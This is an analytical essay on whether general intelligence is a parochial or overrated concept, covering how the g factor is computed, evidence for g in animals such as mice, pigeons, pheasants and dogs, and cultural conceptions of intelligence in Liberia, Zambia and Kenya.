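# Is Intelligence a Narrow or Overestimated Measure? The Argument from Culture and the Argument from Evolution

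## What the dispute is about and what its terms mean

General intelligence is the capacity to solve, or learn to solve, many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists measure how much people differ in it, biologists look for it in other animals, and AI researchers try to build machines that have it. Most of them assume that general intelligence is real and important. Their critics, who include archaeologists, philosophers and writers on technology, doubt one or both of these assumptions. Some hold that humans have defined intelligence to match their own abilities. Others point out that nearly all living things evolved without anyone designing them, and that grass and bacteria thrive without general intelligence.

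These complaints are often made together. In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam call intelligence a human label for an assortment of traits, and in the next paragraph they add that it is not central to the success of most life. A study of words and tests could support the first claim, but the second would need evidence from biology.

### Four claims that need different evidence

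One claim is that intelligence grasps only part of reality. Hardly anyone denies the weak form of this claim. Mantis shrimp, for example, see polarised light, which people can barely detect. The strong form is that humans will never understand some of the world, or that evolved minds picture the world falsely because a useful picture took fewer resources than a true one. Research on perception and the record of what instruments and mathematics have added to the senses are both relevant here. People discovered polarisation and make sunglasses that filter polarised light, so having limited senses does not by itself mean that our knowledge is equally limited.

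A different claim is that the concept of intelligence belongs to particular cultures, or to one species. Sabers en acció's *Psychology, human difference, and the controversial history of intelligence science* traces the modern idea to the Enlightenment and notes that other cultures have understood intelligence very differently. The Hinternet's *The Problem with “Animal Intelligence”* adds that in most times and places people did not regard intelligence as the trait that sets humans apart. The introduction to a book from Berghahn Books goes further and places the word closer to folklore than to science. On the species version, Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* describes how researchers compare animals with human infants and choose tasks that suit human strengths. Testing the cultural version would mean asking what different societies praise as clever, and whether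 scores on mental tests correlate in the same way everywhere. Testing the species version would require tasks that do not favour an animal with hands and good eyes.

The local origin of a concept does not settle whether it refers to anything real. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, retells the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's example of the everyday word "fish", which once covered whales and seals and which zoologists replaced with a narrower concept that served them better. Desmond and Haslam draw a comparison with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was present in everything that burns but that does not exist.

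Another claim is that people overestimate what intelligence can do, or what it is worth. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that curing cancer takes experiments on living cells, which thinking cannot speed up, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. These examples show that thought without data is not enough, but they leave open how much intelligence contributes, because somebody also had to think of the collider. Kelly himself accepts that a very capable AI would speed science up. Comparisons in which intelligence rises while data, money and time stay the same would help answer the question, but they are hard to find. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds Kelly's case against superhuman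 AI unconvincing, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the related thesis that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.

The last claim is that evolution produced complex life without intelligence. Fossils, genetics and an account of how natural selection works all bear on it. It is the least controversial of the four claims, at least if "intelligence" means something that brains do, and most of the dispute is about what follows from it.

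Two examples show how little may follow from either argument. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that oxygenated the early atmosphere, have no nervous system and have lasted for roughly 2.7 to 3.5 billion years. People eradicated smallpox less than two centuries after Edward Jenner's first vaccine. Klotz (2026) mentions both in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*. The cyanobacteria fit the claim about evolution perfectly. The end of smallpox is strong evidence against the claim that intelligence has little power, and would remain so even if the concept of intelligence turned out to be a European invention, because the vaccine works whatever theory of the mind the doctor holds. Kelly's narrower point still holds, because the campaign needed vaccinators and years of fieldwork as well as ideas.

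### Three things the word can mean

Carnap also offers a warning about arguments of this sort. In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers disagreed about how to define probability. Chen recounts that Carnap concluded they had two separate concepts in mind. One was the degree to which evidence confirms a statement, and the other was the relative frequency of an event in the long run. No wider concept covered both, and anyone who didn't say which they meant ran into trouble.

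The meaning of "intelligence" is at least as disputed. Chen reviews six rival definitions, which equate it with IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, or prediction. Chen still hopes to extend the prediction-based definition into a single one, so that "more intelligent" will mean the same thing for a person and a machine. For this dispute, we need to distinguish only three uses of the word.

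Psychologists who give mental tests usually use "intelligence" to mean a difference between individuals. Their central finding is the general factor, or g, which summarizes statistically how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. g describes a population, not an individual. If everyone in a country had exactly the same abilities, the tests would show no differences and therefore no g, but they could all still learn a language or mend a roof.

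Those inhabitants would have intelligence in another sense, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In this sense, an agent can be intelligent on its own and need not be human. It does need a goal, and *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) points out that the definition is less clear where behaviour has no well-defined goal, environment or reward.

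Some writers also apply the word "intelligence" to a process. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) counts as intelligent any agent that can learn a model and follow the principles encoded in it, including inherited preferences. It then asks whether this description extends to the entire biosphere, with evolution as the governing process. If it does, the claim that evolution produced complex life without intelligence is false under this definition, even though the facts about evolution are the same. Much of the disagreement over that claim is about what "intelligence" means.

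The part of the dispute that is not about words depends on how evolution works. Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when heritable variants differ in how many offspring they leave. If a drug kills most of the bacteria in a wound and a few carry a mutation that protects them, the next generation will consist mostly of their descendants. Fitness is the expected number of offspring that a variant leaves, usually relative to its rivals. It is an average for the type in a given environment, so a resistant bacterium can have high fitness and still dry out and die. Foresight means choosing among options by representing their future results before trying them, as a chess player does. Nothing in the wound does this, and whether any bacteria carried the mutation before the drug arrived did not depend on what the drug would do.

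Fitness also differs from the survival of a species. Klotz stresses that a trait can help the individuals that have it and still make their whole lineage more likely to die out.

### Realism and pluralism

The claim that the concept of intelligence is parochial stems from a disagreement about what kind of thing intelligence is. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, sort the positions into two camps. Intelligence realists hold that intelligence is a single computational process, whether it occurs in a dolphin or a computer. They think that science can discover this process and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, each of which makes sense only in the environment where it evolved. They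 therefore consider it impossible or pointless to compare the intelligence of an octopus with that of a crow.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that "realism" in this sense combines two ideas, that intelligence exists and that it is one thing. They combine them because the two usually go together in the AI research they examine, though someone could accept the first and deny the second.

Pluralists' main example is the desert ant, which forages over ground with hardly any landmarks. It finds its way home by path integration, which means it measures how far it has gone and in which directions, and calculates the return path. This method would do very badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and an animal can navigate by the many landmarks instead. Each method is the best one where it evolved. Pluralists conclude that the realist must give up the idea of a universal optimum, either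 outright or by admitting that what is optimal depends on context.

Realists reply that this confuses the problem with the solution. In their view, ants and people face the same abstract problem of planning a path under uncertainty, and they solve it approximately in different ways. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a category that human analysts impose afterwards. They hold that an ant in a desert and a person in a city have different problems because they are different agents in different environments.

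The ant is a problem for anyone who believes that one method works best everywhere. A realist need not believe that, and Oldenburg and colleagues themselves say that realism allows different systems to be optimal under different resource limits. A realist can test an animal in many environments and add up the results. The ant would then score very well in the desert but poorly overall, and an animal able to learn both methods would beat it. But adding up the results requires deciding how much weight to give a desert relative to a forest, and the pluralists are right that nothing about ants or deserts determines those weights.

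Their answer about path planning is weaker, because it rules out too many comparisons. If every pairing of an agent with an environment has its own problem, a fair comparison has to account for the exact pairing, and then, as Oldenburg and colleagues observe, one is comparing the thing with itself. Yet it would be strange if nobody could say that one ant finds the nest more reliably than another from the same colony. If that comparison is allowed, whether it can extend to ants of another species or to bees seems like something to settle case by case.

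A more serious objection to pluralism comes from the same paper. If intelligence means whatever cognitive strategy lets a creature succeed in its own environment, and there is no outside standard, then nearly every species that has survived qualifies. Calling an animal intelligent then means only that its way of coping works. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that this follows. They suggest that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents or how efficient it is given its surroundings, and to treat the answers as holding only for the agents being compared.

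*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* grants that its definition may blur the line between intelligence and life, but says that merging the two can be useful. Desmond and Haslam would rather not say that each species has its own intelligence, because they think the phrase has too many unwanted associations. Their position is easier for a critic to hold, because a word that covers every living thing cannot be used to argue that people value one of those things too highly.

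Pluralism is in similar tension with the charge of overestimation. The claim that people overrate intelligence assumes that there is some quantity of it, or of its effects, that they misjudge. Kelly holds both that intelligence has no single dimension and that people exaggerate its importance for progress. He stays consistent by writing that "intelligences", in the plural, are only one factor in progress. But his argument then has to work for each kind of thinking separately, and his examples from medicine and physics are about thinking in general.

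Few researchers have to commit fully to one view. A researcher might believe that a universal process exists and still test each ability separately, because no good universal measure is available yet. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for such mixed positions and describe the two views as ends of a spectrum.

### Valuable for what

Anyone who calls intelligence overestimated must also say which kind of value is being overestimated, and Klotz distinguishes three. Survival value is what a trait contributes to the persistence of a species. Instrumental value is usefulness as a means to some end, whatever the end is. Intrinsic value is worth that does not depend on consequences, which many people would claim for understanding or for the appreciation of beauty.

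Something can be useful without having survival value, and it can be worth pursuing without having either. Anaesthetics are useful to anyone who needs an operation, but they do almost nothing to prolong humanity's existence. A proof about prime numbers may help nobody survive and have no application, yet a mathematician may still think it worth a decade of work. Survival value and usefulness also require different evidence. The fossil record and comparisons of living species bear on survival value, while evidence of usefulness comes from what people or other animals do with their intelligence that they could not do otherwise.

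Klotz mainly challenges the survival value of general intelligence, arguing that nobody has shown it to be an advantage over evolutionary time. But he does not always distinguish survival value from other kinds. He discusses the hope that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with general intelligence at or above a human level, will solve pressing problems and improve human welfare. He treats this hope as a claim about survival, so that doubts about survival would undermine it. The example of anaesthetics suggests otherwise, since a machine could relieve a great deal of suffering without helping the species survive any longer.

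Klotz is more cautious about intrinsic value. Counting surviving species cannot show whether understanding is worth having for its own sake. Klotz partly grants this, and asks instead whether goods like understanding outweigh the dangers he thinks a generally intelligent species creates for itself.

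## How a general factor of intelligence is found in people and other animals

Desmond and Haslam claim that intelligence is a label for an assortment of traits. This seems to conflict with the general factor of intelligence, or g, one of the most reliable results in psychology. In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman described the positive correlations between people's scores on different tests that g is based on. Researchers have found these correlations many times since, including outside Western countries and between tests that have little in common. Some biologists think other animals have a general factor too. Whether a general factor makes intelligence one thing depends on how researchers calculate it and what causes it.

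### From test scores to a factor

Suppose 500 adults take four tests. They define words, do arithmetic in their heads, copy patterns with coloured blocks and repeat strings of digits backwards. The scores come in different units, so a researcher rescales each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean and measures how much people's scores differ.) The variances of the four tests then add up to 4.

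Next the researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests, plotted against each other, form a rising straight line. A correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and a negative correlation means that people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. Four tests make six pairs, and the researcher puts their correlations in a grid called the correlation matrix. Suppose that all six correlations are 0.4, which is modest. Squaring 0.4 gives 0.16, so differences in vocabulary scores account for only 16% of the variance in arithmetic scores.

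The last step is to replace each person's four scores with one that keeps as much as possible of the differences between people. In principal component analysis, the researcher looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that has the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise choosing bigger weights would increase the variance. With equal correlations, the best weights are also equal, so each test gets a weight of ½. The variance of the sum is then ¼ × (4 + 12 × 0.4) = 2.2, where the 4 is the sum of the tests' own variances and the 12 counts each of the six pairs of tests twice. Psychologists call this weighted sum the first component and would say that it explains 55% of the variance, since the total variance is 4.

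When any number of tests p all correlate at r, the first component's share is:

(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

Five animal tasks that correlate at only 0.2 therefore give 1.8 / 5, or 36%, even though an animal's score on one task accounts for just 4% of the variance in another. Five uncorrelated tasks would still give 20%, since the largest of five components can't be smaller than a fifth. The share also depends on the number of tasks. Adding five more that correlated just as well would lower it from 36% to 28%.

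Factor analysis is a related method that gives lower figures. The researcher assumes that each score depends partly on something the tests share and partly on things specific to that test, including error, and tries to explain only the shared part. In the examples above, a single factor would account for 40% of the variance in the four human tests and 20% in the five animal tasks. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and for the human tests it is 0.63, the square root of 0.4. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (van Horik, Langley and colleagues, 2018) recommends factor analysis over principal components for studying the structure of animal abilities. Researchers have used both methods, so the percentages they report are not always comparable.

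The numbers are much higher for people than in the animal example. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that full IQ tests usually include 11 to 17 measures and that the first factor explains about half of the variance. With 14 measures, a first component that explains half of the variance requires an average correlation of roughly 0.46 between measures.

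When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, a general factor is bound to appear. A theorem Oskar Perron proved in 1907 guarantees that the first component of their correlation matrix gives every test a weight with the same sign. So if a paper reports that all its tests correlated positively and that all of them loaded positively on the first component, the second result follows from the first. The positive correlations are the empirical finding, since they could have turned out otherwise.

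Because g describes a population, the 55% in the example is a share of the differences among 500 people, not of anyone's ability. A researcher can calculate one woman's score on the factor, but it is a weighted sum of how far she is above or below the group's average on each test, so it would be different in another group. The correlations also depend on who takes the tests. If only physics students took them, they would differ less in ability and the correlations would probably shrink, so psychologists who want a strong g factor test a large and varied sample. Finding out how many kinds of problem a single agent can solve requires a different measure, which AI researchers have tried to provide.

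### What could produce the pattern

Spearman thought one underlying cause affected performance on every test, and speculated that it was a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of neurons and the capacity of working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. If each of the four tests correlates at 0.63 with such a cause, and nothing else connects them, any two tests will correlate at 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.4.

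In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could correlate in this way without a general cause. If the mind had 100 small, independent processes and each test drew on 40 of them at random, two tests would share 16 processes on average. If all processes counted equally, the correlation between the tests would be 16 / 40, or 0.4 again. Only two or three of the 100 processes would contribute to all four tests.

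Modern psychologists have developed this idea of overlap. Working memory, attention and processing speed may each contribute to many tests, and Flaim and Blaisdell say the complex tests with the highest loadings probably need several such processes. They also describe a theory by Kovacs and Conway in which weakness in one ability limits the others, though it is unclear which ability this would be.

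Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities might also strengthen each other as people grow up. A child who reads well learns more from a mathematics book, and a child with a good memory learns words faster. Suppose that four abilities start out unrelated and equally variable, and that each settles at its starting value plus 0.136 times the sum of the other three's final values. Every pair would then have a correlation of 0.4, although the abilities have no common cause and share no processes.

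All three models produce the same correlation matrix, and therefore the same first component, which accounts for 55% of the variance. No analysis of that matrix can show which model is right, but other kinds of evidence might. For example, if abilities strengthen each other, the correlations should be weak in very young children and grow with age. Brain scans have linked many tasks to the frontal cortex and its connections with the parietal cortex, but this fits a single cause and overlapping processes equally well. One could learn more by changing a process in the brain and seeing which abilities suffer. Flaim and Blaisdell point out that such experiments are feasible only in animals, which is one reason to ask whether animals have g at all.

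Someone can therefore accept everything psychologists have found about g and still deny that intelligence is one process. Realists need an additional argument to show that it is, and Thomson's model is an example of how they could be wrong.

### Looking for g in other animals

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the animal research in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). They concluded that the results were consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still needed to check whether the factors they had extracted really represented general intelligence. In the 28 commentaries published with the article, some critics objected that positive correlations among all the tests are not evidence of a general ability. Others objected that the article used "general intelligence" in several non-equivalent senses.

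The longest series of results comes from mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues gave them five learning tasks in several experiments, and Flaim and Blaisdell report that performance on all the tasks correlated positively and that the first factor explained 38% to 43% of the variance. If these are principal components, the formula above implies an average correlation of no more than about 0.23 to 0.29, because unequal correlations with the same average can only make the component larger. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, object that the tasks in mouse batteries are basically all spatial. If so, the results may reflect how well a mouse navigates more than how intelligent it is.

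Flaim and Blaisdell trained 22 pigeons on four touchscreen tasks, which took the birds 84 days on average. In one task, the pigeons learned which picture of a food went with which picture of an animal. In another, they learned whether a blue or a yellow circle earned them grain, and relearned it each time the rule switched. In a third, they remembered a red or green circle for up to eight seconds, and in the last, they pecked at a circle when it lit up. The memory task gave two scores, one for how well a bird could tell the circles apart and one for how fast its memory faded, so there were five measures.

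The first component explained 36% of the variance, which is what five tasks would give if every pair correlated at 0.2. But the correlations between the pigeons' scores ranged from −0.49 to 0.44 halfway through training and averaged only 0.13. A second component explained another 32%. The birds were 1 to 18 years old, and the older ones scored lower on this component.

Flaim and Blaisdell distrusted the speed task because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. When they left it out, every measure loaded positively on the first component, which then explained 44% or 45% of the variance. They take this as evidence for a factor similar to g. I would not put much weight on it, since only three tasks remained and the picture task had a loading of 0.25 at one stage of training and 0.16 at the other. None of the correlations between tasks was significant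 after correction for multiple comparisons, and they acknowledge that their sample was too small.

In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. The tasks included finding hidden food, telling quantities apart and reaching around a transparent barrier. The tasks' estimated loadings on the general factor were between 0.25 and 0.54, so the factor accounted for 6% to 29% of the variance in performance, depending on the task, and about 13% on average. All the loadings were positive, but they could not have been negative in this model, because the researchers calculated each one as the square root of a share of variance.

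In a more informative check, they estimated each monkey's general ability and then compared pairs of monkeys on each task. The monkey with the higher estimate did better in 64.5% of the comparisons that were not ties. Since the estimates came from the same data, even random scores would produce some agreement, but only about 2% of 10,000 random datasets produced more than the real data did. So tamarins in this group that did better on one task probably tended to do better on others, though the tendency was small.

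When effects are this small, the choice of tasks can determine whether a factor appears. Van Horik and colleagues raised 200 pheasant chicks under identical conditions and tested them on nine tasks. Only 31 chicks completed all nine. The chicks pecked through paper to reach mealworms, caught a worm that moved on the hand of a clock, learned which colour or position marked the food, and reached into the open end of a transparent tube. With all nine tasks in the analysis, the first factor explained 24% of the variance. This was no more than chance could produce, based on a comparison with 1,000 randomly shuffled versions of the data.

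They then repeated the analysis for each of the 84 ways of choosing six tasks from the nine. In 14 of these batteries, the first factor was larger than expected by chance and explained between 28% and 36% of the variance, similar to figures that other researchers have treated as evidence of g. A team that happened to use one of those 14 batteries could have reported that pheasants have general intelligence. Even in these batteries the factor was odd, because in all eight that included the transparent tube, chicks with high scores on the factor tended to do worse on that task.

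Unreliable measurement may explain part of this. In two of the pheasant tasks, chicks had to learn which of two colours marked the food. The tasks differed only in the colours used, yet the correlation between chicks' scores on them was −0.07. If a chick's score doesn't predict its score on almost the same task, it is unlikely to predict its scores on different ones.

Unreliable measurement also makes abilities look less related than they are. If half of the variance in each of two tasks is random error, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. Low correlations in animals therefore do not rule out a g as strong as the human one, although they are not evidence for it.

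A study of pet dogs dealt with this problem better than most. In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) tested 129 dogs and retested many of them to see which measures were consistent. Five measures loaded on a common factor, which explained 30% of the common variance, or 28% after the researchers removed the effect of age. The measures formed two groups, one made up of persistence, problem-solving and memory, and the other of two measures of learning. The groups correlated at 0.47.

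In 72 dogs that took the tests again within six months, a model with a general factor above the two groups of tests fitted the data better than a model with unrelated groups or one with only a general factor. This is weaker support for a canine g than it seems, because with only two groups, a factor above them is another way to express the correlation between them. But Bognár and colleagues also gave 59 of the dogs a separate task that involved learning which side a plate of food would be on. Dogs with higher scores on the general factor needed fewer trials (r = −0.42). A general factor ought to predict performance on tasks outside the tests used to derive it, and few animal studies have checked whether it does.

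However, the dog factor may not be purely cognitive. Dogs with high scores explored more, and their owners described them as more excitable and more responsive to training. Several tasks involved working with a stranger for bits of food, so a dog that enjoyed this would have had an advantage on all of them.

*Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* (2021), by Henke-von der Malsburg, Kappeler and Fichtel, reports no general factor in two species of mouse lemur in Madagascar. The researchers caught 120 grey mouse lemurs and 34 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs and tested them over a few nights. Many animals missed some of the ten cognitive tests, so the larger analysis covered 76 grey mouse lemurs and 19 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs. Nineteen animals are too few to rule out a modest general factor, and some scores were hardly repeatable. Still, the result is evidence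 against a strong general factor in grey mouse lemurs, at least on these tests.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Poirier and colleagues combined correlations between tasks from many animal studies and found an average of a little under 0.2. In a battery of five tasks, an average that size produces a first component that explains about 35% of the variance. The animal average is less than half the average correlation between the parts of a typical human IQ test.

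### General intelligence across species

Everything so far concerns differences between individuals of one species. Biologists who compare species look for a different factor, which they call G. To calculate it, they use each species' average score or rank instead of individual scores, and ask whether species that do well on one task also do well on others.

Neither factor implies the other. Within each of ten monkey species, individuals with better memories might be no better at using tools, so there would be no g. There would still be a G if the species with better average memory also had better average tool use. Every species could also have a strong g while each is best at a different task, which would leave no G.

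The largest comparisons suggest a general factor of intelligence (G) in primates. Amici and colleagues describe a study in which Reader and colleagues compared 62 species on tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and ways of extracting food. One factor explained over 65% of the variance. Deaner and colleagues compared 24 genera (groups of closely related species) and found that those that did well in one domain tended to do well in many others. Banerjee and colleagues report that the general factor in Deaner's study correctly predicted 85% of pairwise comparisons, versus 64.5% in their own study of tamarins. If the two datasets were similarly noisy, primate genera differ in general ability by more than individual tamarins do.

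A G could arise from separate skills that evolve together, rather than from a single capacity. Amici and colleagues suggest, for example, that life in groups could favour both social coordination and reasoning by analogy. They also caution that when a comparison combines studies by different teams, a difference in procedure can look like a difference between species. Their own analysis used data on 99 apes and monkeys of seven species, tested with comparable procedures on 17 tasks. General differences between species accounted for 17% of the variance, and differences specific to one domain, such as memory or self-control, for another 17%. Individual differences mattered little. This suggests that G is real but no more important than the specialised differences.

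The two lemur species illustrate such specialisation. Grey mouse lemurs live in many habitats and eat a varied diet, while Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs live in only one small area and have a much narrower diet. Henke-von der Malsburg and colleagues found that the grey mouse lemurs were better at opening food wells and made fewer errors in a maze, but Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs learned faster which pattern marked a piece of banana. Amici and colleagues argue that when one species does better on some tasks and the other does better on others, they must differ in some domain-specific ability. This argument works only if the tasks measure ability. Its conclusion is also compatible with a general factor, just as a person can be better at arithmetic than a friend with a higher IQ.

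Euan Macphail, a British psychologist, doubted that tasks like these measure differences in intelligence. In the 1980s he proposed that researchers adopt the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrate species do not differ in intelligence. An animal can fail a task because it can't see the stimulus properly, has the wrong kind of body, or isn't hungry enough. Macphail argued that researchers must rule out such explanations before concluding that one species is more intelligent than another, and he thought they had not yet done so. His hypothesis is compatible with g, since individuals may differ even if species do not, but it conflicts with the usual interpretation of G.

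The studies in this section contain many examples of what worried him. Tests of self-control often use transparent plastic, which confuses some species. The pheasants entered the testing chamber voluntarily, so the 31 that finished may have been unusually bold or hungry. The spider monkeys in Amici and colleagues' data had never taken part in cognitive tests and needed extra time to get used to the experimenters. Comparisons between chimpanzees and children raise similar problems.

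Even the same task can measure different things in different species. Flaim and Blaisdell cite an early study in which children's ability to learn which picture came with a reward was unrelated to their IQ. In mice and birds, however, simple learning of this kind does load on the general factor. They explain the difference by arguing that a task is more demanding when it is new. People have had years of school by the time they take such a test, but a laboratory animal may never have seen anything like it.

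The lemur results are weaker evidence against Macphail than they seem. The grey lemurs were also more persistent, and persistence helps an animal open a box. Henke-von der Malsburg and colleagues suggest that the specialists' lower persistence may have helped them learn the patterns, because they gave up sooner on unrewarded choices. A difference in persistence could therefore explain why the grey lemurs did better with the box and the specialists did better with the patterns, though it is harder to see how it would explain the maze results.

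Macphail's hypothesis is a useful check on researchers' conclusions, but it is difficult to refute. Whatever a researcher controls for, a defender can attribute the result to another difference in perception or motivation. Better evidence against it would be a species that does well on many tasks with different rewards and physical demands, and the primate comparisons partly provide this.

### Is intelligence only a label?

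Desmond and Haslam argue that people treat intelligence as one thing because the traits they associate with it occur together in humans. Someone who speaks in complex sentences can almost certainly also plan dinner, in their view because language is a sign that the speaker is human, and humans are good at planning. People then apply the same inference to a sea otter that uses tools, and half expect it to count or recognise itself in a mirror.

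Desmond and Haslam also suggest why the label of intelligence is so natural. In their account, our ancestors benefited from noticing who had found a way to survive leopards and copying that person. They think we call behaviour intelligent when it solves a problem in a way that surprises us, and stop calling it intelligent once we understand how it works. They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but depends on where the observer stands and on what human eyes can see.

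The existence of g contradicts only part of this. Traits can occur together in every member of a species without being correlated. Nearly all of the 500 adults in the earlier example can speak and plan, but g depends on whether those who are better at one thing also tend to be better at another. But Desmond and Haslam describe the traits as "independent", which is wrong for human mental abilities in the statistical sense of the word. If 14 tests were independent, the first component would explain about 7% of the variance in a large sample, but it actually explains about half.

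They could reply that they meant separate traits, which evolved at different times. Thomson's model supports them on this point, since it produces g from a jumble of 100 processes. Banerjee and colleagues also see no conflict between specialised modules and a general factor, because some global property of brain tissue could make all the modules work better or worse.

The animal evidence mostly supports Desmond and Haslam's warning about sea otters. The average correlation between skills is below 0.2, so we can infer little about one of an animal's skills from another. The main exception is comparisons between primate species, where tool use correlates with innovation and social learning, so an inference from one to the others is reasonable. We don't know whether that inference would also work for otters.

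Dogs with high scores on the common factor learned a separate task in fewer trials. An observer's surprise cannot explain that result, though it may explain why people call a dog clever. Observers have more influence when they choose the tasks, as the 84 pheasant batteries showed. None of those batteries tested how well a pheasant hides from a hawk, and the pigeon tests did not include finding the way home. A battery of such tasks might give the same general factor, a different one, or none.

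## Whether intelligence means the same thing in every culture

Psychologists choose the tasks in human intelligence tests too, and Europeans and Americans designed most of the well-known ones. Critics often conclude that intelligence is a Western idea. They might mean that other languages lack a word with the same meaning, that other societies admire different behaviour, or that people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others in Western countries but not elsewhere. Studies in Africa and Asia support the first two claims. The third is probably false, though most of the evidence against it comes from tests much like Western ones.

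One of these claims can be true without the others. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue where English has one, but a spectrometer gives the same readings in Moscow and London. Similarly, two languages could have different categories of clever behaviour even if the correlations between test scores were the same among speakers of both.

### What different societies call clever

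The best-known example comes from the Kpelle, a rice-farming people in Liberia. In a study published in 1971, the psychologist Michael Cole and colleagues gave Kpelle adults 20 familiar objects, including foods and tools, and asked them to group the ones that belonged together. Western psychologists usually consider it more advanced to sort by category, with foods in one pile and tools in another. Many of the Kpelle adults sorted by use instead. For example, they put a knife with an orange because the knife cuts the orange.

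Joseph Glick, one of Cole's co-authors, later recalled that some Kpelle participants grouped objects by how they were used together, such as a knife with an orange, and said a wise man would do it this way. When an exasperated experimenter finally asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the objects into neat piles by category, such as foods and tools.

This anecdote shows that some of the people who sorted by use could also have sorted by category and had a reason not to, though it doesn't show how many. A psychologist who looked only at the scores would have mistaken a difference in what people considered a good answer for a difference in ability. Macphail had the same worry about tests of animals.

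Among the Chewa of eastern Zambia, the closest word to the English "intelligence" is *nzelu*. The psychologist Robert Serpell studied it by asking adults in a village which local children they would choose for various imagined jobs, and why. Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, a review of his book, quotes his conclusion that nzelu has three dimensions, which roughly match wisdom, cleverness and responsibility. The American broadcaster WGBH gives the Chewa words for cleverness, *chenjela*, and responsibility, *tumikila*. A child who is clever but not responsible therefore has only part of nzelu.

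*The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues, 2001) compared local judgements with test scores among Luo people in rural Kenya, who mainly use four words to describe an intelligent person. *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World* (Sternberg, 2002) translates *rieko* as knowledge and skills, *luoro* as respect, *winjo* as understanding how to handle real-life problems, and *paro* as initiative. Other children, teachers and adults in the community rated children on these qualities. The ratings formed two groups, which the researchers called cognitive competence and social-emotional competence. Of the four qualities, only *rieko* was related to the children's scores on Western tests and to their marks in English and mathematics.

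The Western concept of intelligence therefore makes some sense to the Luo, who have a word for something close to what IQ tests measure. Villagers can recognise this quality in a child, but they count it as only one of several parts of intelligence, so an IQ test does not measure everything they mean by an intelligent child.

Even in the West, people may define intelligence more broadly than IQ tests do. When Robert Sternberg, an American psychologist known for criticizing IQ tests, and his colleagues asked ordinary Americans about intelligence, the answers combined practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. Sternberg thinks conventional tests measure only the first. In Taiwan, people's ideas of intelligence included understanding oneself and others, and knowing when to show or hide one's intelligence. Researchers in Uganda found that villagers associated intelligence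 with taking time to think, whereas many IQ tests reward speed. Mpofu (2011), in *Understanding Human Abilities in Sub-Saharan African Settings*, argues that researchers learn more by starting with the qualities a community values than by checking who fits their own categories.

Adults' values can also affect how well children do at school. Sternberg describes a study of 359 parents from several ethnic groups in San Jose, California. The more closely parents' ideas of intelligence matched those of their children's teachers, the better the children did. Teachers may have favoured children who behaved as they thought intelligent children should. But parents who thought like teachers may also have had more schooling, which would help their children whatever the teachers believed.

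Teachers' and parents' judgements differed in a Zambian study too. Ngenda asked children aged four to six to make a person out of clay and scored the models for detail. In a city preschool, the scores of 60 children correlated at 0.75 with a teacher's ratings of their intelligence. In a rural community without a preschool, the correlation with parents' ratings was only 0.21 and not statistically significant. This fits the idea that villagers and teachers value different things in a child, but the ratings are not fully comparable, because the teacher could compare all 60 children, while each parent rated their own child and some parents are more generous than others.

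### Herbal medicine and school tests

In *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, Sternberg (2001) describes how he and his colleagues tried to find out whether children who are good at a skill that their community values, but that IQ tests leave out, also tend to do well on the tests. They tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 (43 boys and 42 girls) in a village in western Kenya. Most of the children had parasitic infections at any given time, and villagers treated such illnesses with herbs. The children used their knowledge of these herbs about once a week, on themselves or others.

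The researchers asked the children to identify the medicines and to say where they came from, what they treated and what the right dose was. They also gave them Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, and vocabulary tests in English and in Dholuo, the language the children spoke at home. Knowledge of herbal medicines was unrelated to scores on the puzzles, but children who knew more about the medicines tended to do worse on tests of learned academic knowledge. Controlling for the families' socioeconomic status did not remove the pattern.

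With 85 children, a negative correlation usually has to be stronger than about −0.21 to be statistically significant, so the significant ones were probably at least that strong. The sample was too small to rule out a weak positive correlation between herbal knowledge and scores on the puzzles.

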